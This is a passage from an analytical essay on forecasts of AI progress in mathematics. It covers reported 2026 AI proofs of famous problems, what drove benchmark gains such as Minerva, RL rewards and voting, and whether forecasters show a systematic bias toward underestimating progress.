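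OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof with its announcement, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement it proves matches the famous problem. In late November, mathematicians said the proof appeared correct but nobody had fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same model, with claimed solutions to 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so these were roughly 9% of the total. The average solution took as much computation as three hours of reasoning with the models that OpenAI sells to the public. Most attempts used the same prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open, according to the newsletter thezvi (2026).

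Some of the claimed results are major. Mathematicians already knew of a region containing no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, but it narrows further up the complex plane. One manuscript replaces it with a strip of constant width. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich said that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, mathematics' best known prize. Another manuscript shows that, for large *n*, a computer can multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, down from a previous best exponent of about 2.37. Neither this method nor a related one for multiplying whole numbers is fast enough to use in practice yet.

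In October, readers had to rely on the manuscript alone for most of the 372 problems. Only 127 of the solutions, about a third, came with formal proofs, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only ten. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs. Thezvi took the small number of withdrawals as a good sign, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake, but it was a weak sign so soon after the release. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and few people can have read them closely.

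The 9% is also hard to use in a forecast. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it solved mainly the easier ones or a fair sample. The number of solved problems doesn't measure how much mathematicians have learned, either. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies were using open problems to test their models in a way that could close off lines of inquiry without adding to understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed the letter.

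### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the zeros at the negative even integers. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers about as evenly as they can be.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it improved a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros of the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

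On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, consisting of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. By his account, he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting but depends on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had supplied.

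Anthropic had made its stock market debut the day before, so an exaggerated claim would have been profitable. But anyone with enough computing power could check the Lean files. Hindustan Times expected the checks to take weeks. They took a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof on four grounds:

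1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's files without errors.
3. Two independent tools had compared the theorem in his files with the one in Mathlib and found that they were the same.
4. Several programs, by different people and in different programming languages, had checked the proof and accepted it. Two of these programs come with a formal proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

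The first and third checks address the fault that spoiled many miniF2F problems, where the formal statement differed from the intended one. The Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that the completed checks had found no errors, but a few extra ones were still running on 22 November, including a repeat of the full check with Lean's core program. The files also contain a proof of the hypothesis for Dirichlet functions, a family that includes the zeta function, but not for all the wider families to which mathematicians would like to extend it.

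The Riemann proof is therefore much better verified than most of the October manuscripts, and in early December it was still better verified than the Navier–Stokes proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. But the Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human fully understood it, and by December no academic journal had published a complete account, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

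The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and discussions were continuing, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Under those rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and the institute must wait at least two years after publication before considering a prize.

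### Which forecasts these results can test

The researchers in Grace's survey are the only forecasters in this history who gave a date for AI doing research mathematics, and their milestone is still open. Several of the 2026 results, if they hold up, are good enough for the top journals, and hundreds of solutions from one standard prompt come close to the milestone's "routinely and autonomously". But the milestone also requires the machine to generate the theorems it proves, and people supplied these problems. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century. Claude's August result comes closer, because Anthropic had asked for a proof of the hypothesis and got a different theorem as a by-product, but one example is well short of routine. The median date of 2059 now looks decades too late, though nobody can yet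 say by how much.

Experts' surprise is harder to use as evidence. Brian Conrey, an authority on the Riemann hypothesis, said he "really did not see this coming at all", according to Gulf News. That was his reaction on the day of the announcement, and without an earlier probability estimate we can't tell whether he had given a proof by 2026 a 5% chance or one in a million. Reporters are also more likely to quote an astonished specialist than one who had half expected the news.

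Anthropic's remark in August may well have been right, though it looks more like a failed prediction because a proof followed within three months. The company was talking about one set of techniques and gave no date, and Alpöge describes a proof that grew out of Stepanov's argument.

Even a forecaster who gave a date would have needed to define the event precisely. Suppose that in 2024 her median date for the first AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem was the middle of 2027. If an announcement was enough, the event happened in September 2026, about nine months before her date. If a formal proof had to be independently certified, it happened on 21 November. If the Clay Mathematics Institute had to award the prize under its present rules, it could not happen before December 2028, at least a year and a half after her date. If the AI had to work without a person choosing the approach, the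 Riemann proof would not count, because Alpöge steered it, and the answer would depend on how the checks of the Navier–Stokes proof turn out.

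## Whether the misses share a cause

If a single advance in AI caused all the surprises in mathematics, they amount to roughly one failed forecast, and are weaker evidence that something is wrong with forecasters than if each had its own cause. The proposed causes are either advances that raised the scores or errors in how forecasters reasoned.

### What raised Minerva's score

Google built Minerva by training an existing language model, PaLM, further on mathematical text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports MATH scores for three sizes of model before the extra training, after it, and with majority voting added.

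| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical text | With text and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Even the largest PaLM barely beat the previous record of 6.9%. In log-odds, PaLM accounts for 0.26 of the total rise of 2.61, the mathematical text for 1.66 and voting for 0.69. These shares depend on the order in which we add the three. With the text and voting already in place, going from the smallest model to the largest raises the log-odds by 1.09.

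Model size can't explain why the forecast failed. The smallest Minerva scored 25.4% with voting, twice the Hypermind crowd's median forecast. It was far smaller than GPT-3, which already existed when the crowd made its forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, but the middle-sized Minerva passed 40% with about 6 × 10¹⁰.

The mathematical text helped the most. It came from research papers and from web pages containing formulae. Google preserved the formulae, which had often been removed from earlier collections of web text. A forecaster in 2021 could have foreseen this, at least in outline, because researchers had already made language models better at programming by training them on code.

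The effect of step-by-step reasoning is harder to assess, because Lewkowycz and colleagues didn't test Minerva on MATH without it. Their prompt contained four problems with worked solutions for the model to imitate. Writing out steps was clearly not enough by itself, since PaLM scored only 8.8% that way. But it made voting more useful. On a multiple-choice test, Google had the model write a rationale before each answer so that the vote could draw on different lines of reasoning.

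Minerva's extra training used next-token prediction, as PaLM's training had, with no reinforcement learning. Forecasters' errors about June 2022 therefore did not come from overlooking reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

Overlooking test-time compute explains part of the miss. The largest Minerva model made 64 attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer. Without this voting, it would have scored 33.6%, still 21 percentage points above the crowd's median forecast and well above the 20% that the crowd had thought extremely unlikely. In log-odds, voting accounts for just over a third of the gap between forecast and result.

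Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public model. This general model scored 19.1% without voting, well above the official record of 6.9%, but nobody had published its score. By mid-2022 the record had become a poor guide to what AI could do, partly because so few people had tried to break it.

### How voting turns 40% into 60%

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 40% of its attempts, and its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, so each appears 10% of the time. If it makes five attempts and submits the most common answer, with ties settled at random, it is right about 60% of the time. With 64 attempts, the right answer appears about 26 times on average and each wrong answer about six times, and the submitted answer is wrong only about once in a thousand times.

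The gain from voting is smaller on a whole test because the problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on three of ten problems and 40% of the time on another three, with its errors scattered as before. On the last four, it is right 10% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time. Its average score with one attempt per problem is (3 × 80% + 3 × 40% + 4 × 10%)/10, or 40%. With enough attempts, voting gets the first six problems right and the last four wrong, for a score of 60%.

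With 64 attempts per problem, voting gave Minerva 97% of the accuracy it would reach with many more, because extra votes don't help when the most common answer is wrong. But the 62-billion-parameter model produced the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems. Some of those answers came from faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model reached the right answer through sound reasoning on more than 68% of the problems, compared with 43.4% that it got right by voting. A better way to choose among the model's answers could therefore raise the record without improving the model.

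### The gain of 2023

In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, Steinhardt listed possible improvements and guessed how much each would add to the record score on MATH. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he estimated what had produced the gain. The table compares the two sets of estimates in percentage points.

| Source of gain | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
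|---|---|---|
| Better selection than majority voting | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 (about 10, but disqualified) |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

The estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3. They are guesses, since OpenAI had published little about GPT-4, the model behind the new record.

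On these figures, 11 of the 18 points came from a bigger general model with more and better-balanced training. Specialised mathematical training, the main factor in 2022, made a negative contribution because the researchers used 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. Majority voting added nothing to the gain because Minerva had already used it.

Steinhardt thought the 8 points for step-by-step reasoning came from a training step that the researchers hadn't intended to improve accuracy. They had GPT-4 write solutions to practice problems, kept the ones that reached the correct final answer, and trained the model on them so that it would write solutions in a uniform format. He took the figure from an earlier experiment, in which a similar procedure raised a model's accuracy on school word problems from 74% to 82%. If he was right, automatic answer checking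 was already improving AI's mathematics in 2023, although the researchers used it to select training examples and not yet as a reward.

### Training on rewards from 2024

The clearest evidence of what rewards can do comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its method and measured the same model throughout training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that started from an ordinary language model and learned to reason without any worked solutions from people. Training went as follows:

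1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question.
2. A program gave each answer one reward for being correct and another for following the required format.
3. The procedure compared each answer's reward with the average of the 16, divided the difference by their standard deviation, and made the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so.

If four of the 16 answers are correct and all are properly formatted, each correct answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

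DeepSeek tracked the model's accuracy on the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American competition for strong high school students in which every answer is a number. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. That is 2.95 in log-odds, more than Minerva's jump on MATH. Voting raised accuracy further, to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer during training, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, though it wasn't rewarded for doing so. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, accuracy jumped. Reinforcement learning taught the model to use longer reasoning well, so its effect is hard to separate here from that of test-time compute.

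OpenAI had reported a similar gain the previous September in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. Its general model GPT-4o solved 12% of the same AIME problems on average, while its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000. OpenAI disclosed little about its method. *o1 a technical primer* considers four hypotheses about how o1 works, and describes it as a model that learned by reinforcement learning to search for solutions within its own chain of thought. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o isolates the effect of this training less well than DeepSeek's comparison does, because the two models may differ in other ways.

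AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system behind the silver-medal score of 2024, got its rewards from Lean. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), AlphaProof's neural network reads the current state of a proof, suggests the next commands and estimates how much work remains, while a search program tries the promising branches. The network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from human-written proofs. Very few problems existed in Lean for it to practise on next, so Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm because the system could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

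Hubert and colleagues measured two ways for AlphaProof to use more computation on a new problem. Extending the search from two minutes to twelve hours on one of Google's AI chips raised the share of past olympiad problems solved by more than 10 percentage points. For problems it still hadn't solved, AlphaProof generated simpler or more general variants and trained on those before returning to the original. This added another 15 points but could take hundreds of chip-days per problem. More search could not replace the earlier training, however. The finished system solved about 30% of the past olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, which earlier versions couldn't match with far more steps.

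AlphaProof's network had 3 billion parameters, about 1/180 as many as the largest Minerva, so this advance did not depend on ever larger models.

Specialists saw the resemblance between o1 and the formal provers at once. On the day OpenAI announced o1, Jason Rute, who had worked on formal provers, commented on it in a Lean forum thread (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute 2024, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*). He called OpenAI's approach "very reminiscent" of what worked in theorem proving, namely search at test time combined with self-improvement by reinforcement learning.

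There is less evidence for the models that reached gold-medal level in 2025, because OpenAI and Google have described their training only in outline. Hilton and his critic agreed that the models probably depended on AI getting better at checking proofs written in ordinary language. Huang and Yang claim to have achieved similar results by having public models revise their own proofs, which suggests that extra computation at test time also mattered a good deal. Rewards and longer reasoning therefore probably explain the olympiad result, but this is less certain than it is for R1-Zero or AlphaProof.

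### Errors in the forecasters' reasoning

**Anchoring** means starting from a visible number and adjusting it too little. A forecaster who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament recalled in a comment on *AI forecasting two years in* that Hypermind displayed the current score beside each question. He suspected that this pulled ignorant forecasters' predictions down.

Hypermind's forecast for MMLU in 2023 fits that suspicion. The record in July 2022 was 67.5%, and the crowd's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt said at the time that this seemed too low. One published model held the overall record and Minerva was much better at the science questions, so a model combining their strengths would already score about 74.2%. The actual result was 86.4%.

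The forecaster who suspected anchoring also asked whether Hypermind's crowd figure still included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated. Stale forecasts would produce the same low median as anchoring, and we could distinguish the two only by checking the dates of the individual forecasts. Staleness can't explain the original miss, because all the forecasts for June 2022 were new at the time.

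A more basic problem with blaming anchoring is that any forecast that predicts some progress but too little will fall between the old score and the new one, and so will look anchored. Hypermind's forecasters in 2021 expected scores on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 52% in four years, which is a large increase for people supposedly anchored to the old score.

**Straight-line extrapolation** is the error OpenAI's Mark Chen seemed to have in mind when he spoke to Mint about exponentials. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply the score responds, and σ is the S-shaped function that converts log-odds into a percentage. On such a curve, a given improvement in capability adds points in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p*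 is the current score. The same improvement adds almost four times as many points at 50% as at 7%, so a forecaster who extends the early pace in a straight line will predict too low a score.

But the 2021 crowd's medians for MATH rose at a roughly constant pace in log-odds, as the S-shaped curve would suggest. In 2022, Steinhardt's straight-line extrapolation gave 85% for June 2023, which was far too high, and he came closer by assuming a slowdown. The Metaculus crowd also assumed a slowdown, which made its forecast for 2025 too low. Among the cases here, straight-line extrapolation would have produced forecasts that were too low only for the formal benchmarks.

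There is better written evidence that forecasters **treated new methods as a distant prospect**. They often knew that existing methods wouldn't be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded in 2021 that MATH would need new algorithms. Before Minerva, another forecaster thought for much the same reason that no model would pass 90% on MATH by 2026 or even by 2030, though they allowed that clever prompting might do it. In 2024, *PutnamBench* called for breakthroughs. These forecasters were largely right that new methods were needed, but the methods came within a few years.

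Steinhardt made a milder version of this mistake in 2022. He knew that a verifier, a program that judges a model's solutions, had added 20 points on a test of school word problems. But he doubted that a good one would be easy to build for MATH, whose problems were more varied, and he wasn't sure researchers would seriously try within the year. They did try, and their verifier was the method that added about 10 points and was then disqualified.

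His forecast held up because he also allowed for unspecified advances. He guessed that laboratories published major work on mathematics about 1.1 times a year. If such papers arrive at random, the chance of none in a given year is *e*^−1.1, or 33%. Over three years it falls to *e*^−3.3, or less than 4%. A forecaster who ignores new methods therefore has a fair chance of being right about next year but almost no chance of being right about three years ahead. That may be why the 2022 Metaculus crowd did well on 2023 but underestimated 2025, although one pair of results can't confirm it.

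**Taking human difficulty for machine difficulty** probably contributed too. Lifland called MATH "extremely challenging" when he gave his low forecast, and many educated people would struggle with it. But the two kinds of difficulty can differ greatly. The largest version of Minerva solved half of these competition problems with voting, but was right only a little over 20% of the time on 18-digit additions, which a patient schoolchild can do on paper.

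This mistake doesn't always lead to low forecasts. In 2025 the Epoch AI analyst who relied on FrontierMath's difficulty levels overestimated progress. Christiano tried to avoid the mistake in his olympiad forecast by asking which problems were mechanical enough for a computer, but he still ended up at 8%. Human difficulty is still somewhat useful as a guide, since Minerva did worse in the harder branches of the MATH test.

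**Narrow tails** made several misses worse. The 2021 crowd gave almost no probability to a score as high as Minerva's, and the tournament's superforecasters gave an olympiad gold in 2025 a 2.3% chance. But narrow tails don't explain why the median was too low. Respondents to the survey on FrontierMath also chose intervals of about the right width.

### The causes compared

In the table, the June 2023 column covers only Hypermind, whose median was too low. The formal benchmarks have almost no real forecasts, so their column refers to the trend lines a forecaster could have drawn. A dash means the cause doesn't apply.

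| Proposed cause | MATH, June 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | MATH, June 2025 | Olympiad gold, 2025 | Formal benchmarks | FrontierMath, before o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical training text | Largest part | No | Unclear | Unclear | Part | Unclear |
| Bigger models, more general data | Part | Largest part | Unclear | Unclear | Not for AlphaProof | Unclear |
| More test-time compute | Part | Nothing new | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
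| Rewards for checked answers | No | Only as a filter | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Anchoring on the current score | Possible | Possible | Possible | – | – | Possible |
| Stale forecasts | No | Possible | No | No evidence | – | No evidence |
| Straight-line extrapolation | No | No | No | No | Yes | No evidence |
| New methods treated as distant | Probably | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Yes | Probably |
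| Human difficulty taken for machine difficulty | Probably | No evidence | No evidence | Partly | – | No evidence |
| Tails too narrow | Yes | No | Unclear | For superforecasters | – | Probably not |

None of the technical causes explains every case. Test-time compute comes closest, but it accounts for only about a third of the first miss and added nothing new in 2023. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards did not contribute to the first miss.

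From 2024 onwards, though, rewards and longer reasoning appear in every column. The late rise on MATH, the olympiad gold, the jump on FrontierMath and the rapid gains on formal benchmarks should therefore count as closer to one surprise than four. Minerva was a separate surprise that came mainly from better training text.

Neither explanation, in its simplest form, fits all the misses well. Hilton's premise that automatic checking drove much of the recent progress fits 2024 and 2025, but it can't explain the most famous miss. Cotra's emphasis on growing models and budgets fits 2023 best. It fits 2022 less well, because a small Minerva model was enough to beat the forecast. R1-Zero also made its gains without any increase in size. Spending may still have mattered in other ways, since AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 chip-days (4,000 chips for 20 days).

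Among the forecasting errors, treating new methods as distant applies to the most misses. It is an example of a more general failure, leaving too little room for improvements the forecaster hasn't listed. That general explanation fits all the misses, but it would fit almost any underestimate, because whenever a score comes in above a forecast, the forecaster must have left out or underrated something that helped.

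Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 is the only case where we can compare a full list of possible improvements with the outcome, and it only partly supports the general explanation. He left out just one source of gain, worth 2 of the 18 points, and his forecast was close, as the explanation would predict. But he had expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, and nearly all of them did. A forecaster can therefore list every improvement and still underestimate progress by giving each one too small a chance.

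Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the survey respondents' median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. If they had learned to leave room for the unexpected, it should have helped them on both tests. A more likely reason for their success on FrontierMath is that OpenAI had just published o3's score on it, so many of them had already seen the new method at work.

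### Evidence that would decide

Conditional forecasts would be the most direct test. A platform could ask forecasters to predict the best score on a benchmark in two years, and then to predict it again assuming no laboratory introduces a new training method. If the conditional forecasts were accurate and the ordinary ones too low, forecasters would be underrating new methods. If both were too low, they would be underrating the methods they already knew. Someone would have to define "new" beforehand, which is not easy. For example, voting was new to MATH when Minerva used it, but the idea was older.

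Anchoring would be simpler to test. A platform could show the current score to a random half of its forecasters and see whether their median forecasts were lower than the other half's. It could also publish the date of each forecast, which would settle whether outdated forecasts lower the crowd's forecast.

Lewkowycz and colleagues published enough comparisons to split Minerva's gain into parts, and DeepSeek did the same for R1-Zero. To do this for the gold-medal models of 2025, we would need developers to publish each model's olympiad scores before and after reinforcement learning, with the same limit on how long it could reason.

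## Whether the record shows a systematic bias

Forecasters have a systematic bias if their errors on independent questions go in one direction more often than chance would explain. A calibrated forecaster's median is too low about half the time, so two underestimates in a row don't show bias. If a forecaster underestimated at least nine of ten independent results, bias would be a much better explanation, since chance would produce that only about one time in 93.

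Grey and Segerie call the surprises consistent, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the errors on benchmarks such as MATH systematic. To check these claims, we also have to count the forecasts that were right or too high, and work out how many separate surprises account for the ones that were too low.

### Counting all the forecasts

The table sorts the recent mathematics forecasts in this history by the direction of their error. A forecast counts as too low if the result was above its median, or if it gave less than a 50% chance to something that happened. It counts as about right if it was within a percentage point or a month of the result, or on the correct side of 50%. People whose forecasts went into a crowd's median don't count separately.

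| Outcome | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind 2021 | – | – |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind 2021, Hypermind 2022 | – | Steinhardt, Metaculus 2022 |
| MATH, 2024 | Hypermind 2021, superforecasters, domain experts | – | – |
| MATH, 2025 or later | Hypermind 2021, Metaculus 2022, Samotsvety, a forecaster who doubted 90% by 2030 | – | – |
| Putnam competition | Researchers surveyed in 2016 | – | – |
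| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano, Yudkowsky, a reader of Christiano's post, superforecasters, domain experts, Manifold in July 2025 | – | – |
| Open-source olympiad gold | – | Metaculus in October 2024 | – |
| Hardest olympiad problem, 2022 to 2025 | – | Christiano | – |
| Language models at the 2025 olympiad | Epoch AI's 5% forecast | Epoch AI's 60% forecast | – |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | – | AI Digest survey | Epoch AI's analyst |

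The two famous cases, MATH in 2022 and the olympiad gold medal, contain only underestimates. The full list of 25 forecasts has 18 underestimates (72%), four forecasts that were about right and three overestimates. Calibrated forecasters would produce 18 or more underestimates in 21 misses about one time in 1,300, if the misses were independent.

Some entries could easily have been classified differently. The Manifold market was at 69% in late May 2025, which would have put it in the middle column, but below 50% just before the contest. The two overestimates for June 2023 would have been underestimates if the disqualified GPT-4 result had counted. The table also leaves out forecasts with an unknown or disputed outcome, such as the Metaculus median for MATH in June 2024.

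The researchers' 24-year error about the Putnam competition looks less typical beside a later survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed AI researchers in late 2019 about many of the same milestones. Its even-chance date for the Putnam milestone was 29.3 years earlier than the 2016 respondents' date, although the new wording was stricter. The new wording required a public achievement, whereas the old one required only that a leading laboratory could manage it within a year. We can't find the new date by subtracting 29.3 from 2050, because Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 forecasts by another method, so we can't say whether the 2019 forecast was too early or too late. But two years before the MATH contest, AI researchers no longer expected anything like the delay predicted in 2016.

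### Which errors become famous

People mostly hear about forecasts that went wrong. In September 2025, a Vox newsletter story, *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), included the words "They were all wrong" in its headline. That is a harsh summary even of the AI questions, since domain experts had given the actual outcome on one of them, a reading test called QuALITY, a 43.5% chance.

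Timing creates another kind of selection, because the first milestones that can be checked off are the ones that came early. This also affected Alexander's grading of the 2022 survey. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by adding up the probabilities respondents had given to each milestone happening by a certain date, which gives the number they expected by then. The 2016 respondents expected 3.92 of the milestones by January 2022, and two happened. The 2019 respondents expected 1.65, and one happened. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

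The two milestones that did happen nevertheless came before the dates by which the 2016 respondents had given them an even chance, superhuman poker by about two years and superhuman Atari play by nearly 14. Counting the milestones that had not arrived as well suggests that researchers were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, although these two successes alone would suggest that they were much too pessimistic. The count stops before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the period in which most of the famous surprises happened.

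This second kind of selection affects the mathematics table only a little, since most of its questions had fixed dates that have passed. The exceptions are the Putnam forecast for 2050 and the doubt about reaching 90% on MATH by 2030. Before those dates, results could show that these forecasts underestimated progress, but not that they overestimated it.

### The prediction of 1958

The best-known overestimate in mathematics is much older. In a 1957 lecture, published in 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces their reasoning. They had helped write a program that found proofs of theorems, and research was moving quickly. They admitted that there were still very few successful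 programs of this kind.

No computer had done this by 1967. If the AI proofs of 2026 were the first to qualify, the prediction was 59 years too early, more than twice the error about the Putnam competition. Accepting an earlier computer-assisted proof would make the error smaller. Simon and Newell also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post from 1997, puts the actual wait at 39 years, ending with IBM's victory over Garry Kasparov.

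In a 1998 email exchange about where his predictions had first appeared, Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" that he would repeat for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He could say so partly because the lecture never defined an "important" theorem. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman made a related complaint in 1958, that it was irresponsible to say machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words meant.

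Selection also affects the record of overestimates. Fortune (1958) wrote that a computer might "someday" prove a brand-new theorem. The prediction was correct, but it had no deadline and was unlikely to become famous.

With Simon and Newell included, the count is 18 underestimates, four forecasts that were about right and four overestimates. Their overestimate shows that people don't always underestimate AI in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about the crowds and superforecasters of the 2020s, because Simon and Newell were describing the prospects of their own research. Conversable Economist suggested in April 2020 that the leading experts in a field may be so excited by its advances that they understate its challenges. Entrants in the Hypermind contest, which opened in August 2021, underestimated progress instead.

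### How many surprises there were

The one-in-1,300 figure is valid only if the forecasts failed independently, which they didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives four outcomes a 5% chance each, and all four happen. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of this is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, and her forecasts were almost certainly bad. If the four outcomes always occur together, the chance is 5%, or one in 20, the same as for a single miss.

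Real cases fall between these extremes, but they can be close to the second. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening, and each of four outcomes has a 90% chance with it and a 0.5% chance without it. Each outcome then has a total chance of about 5%. The chance of all four is about 0.05 × 0.9⁴, or 3.3% (one in 30), so four misses of this kind are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

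In the 2022 tournament, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If these are the chances of progress at least that fast, the chance of all four outcomes was about one in 32,000 if the questions were independent. It was 2.3%, or one in 43, if the olympiad medal could come only with the other three.

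Several of the 18 underestimates in the table are even more closely connected. A record score can't fall, so Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022 was enough to exceed the 2021 crowd's medians for 2022, 2023 and 2024, as well as Samotsvety's median for 2026. It also came within two points of the crowd's median for 2025. This one result therefore accounts for four underestimates and nearly accounts for a fifth. The six underestimates about the gold medal all concern one event, and most of the rest depend on the same reasoning methods that probably produced it.

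By this count there were about two large surprises, Minerva and the reasoning models. In the year between them, some forecasts were too high and others too low. Even if forecasters were calibrated, two independent results would both exceed their median forecasts one time in four, so the fact that both surprises were underestimates is by itself negligible evidence of systematic bias.

The size of the errors is harder to excuse. Minerva scored above the 2021 crowd's 90% interval, and the tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold. If each surprise had at most a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of both was at most one in 400. This figure is rough because different groups made the two forecasts, and the 2.3% might refer only to the year 2025. Still, poor distributions are a much more likely explanation than bad luck in both cases.

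But two surprises are too few to distinguish bias clearly from overconfidence. Both would be above the forecasts one time in four if forecasters were merely overconfident, and every time if they always underestimated progress. So they favour an extreme bias over plain overconfidence by at most four to one, and a milder bias by less. A reader who began undecided has reason to lean towards bias, but not to be confident of it.

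Results from outside mathematics add less evidence about bias than their number suggests. Four of the five AI benchmark results in the AI Digest survey were above the median forecasts, two of them only just. If the results were independent and each was equally likely to fall above or below the median, four or more would be above it about 19% of the time. The chance is probably higher here, because Epoch AI found that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all partly measure one general capability.

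### Comparison with simple rules

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This is some evidence against the explanation that forecasters underestimate AI simply because they expect too little change in everything.

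The forecasts about climate technology were far too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

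Forecasters in this tournament therefore did not underestimate change in general. One explanation for both kinds of error is that people assume a moderate pace for every technology, which makes their forecasts too low for fast ones and too high for slow ones. This resembles the habit that Alexander saw in experts' predicted dates.

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

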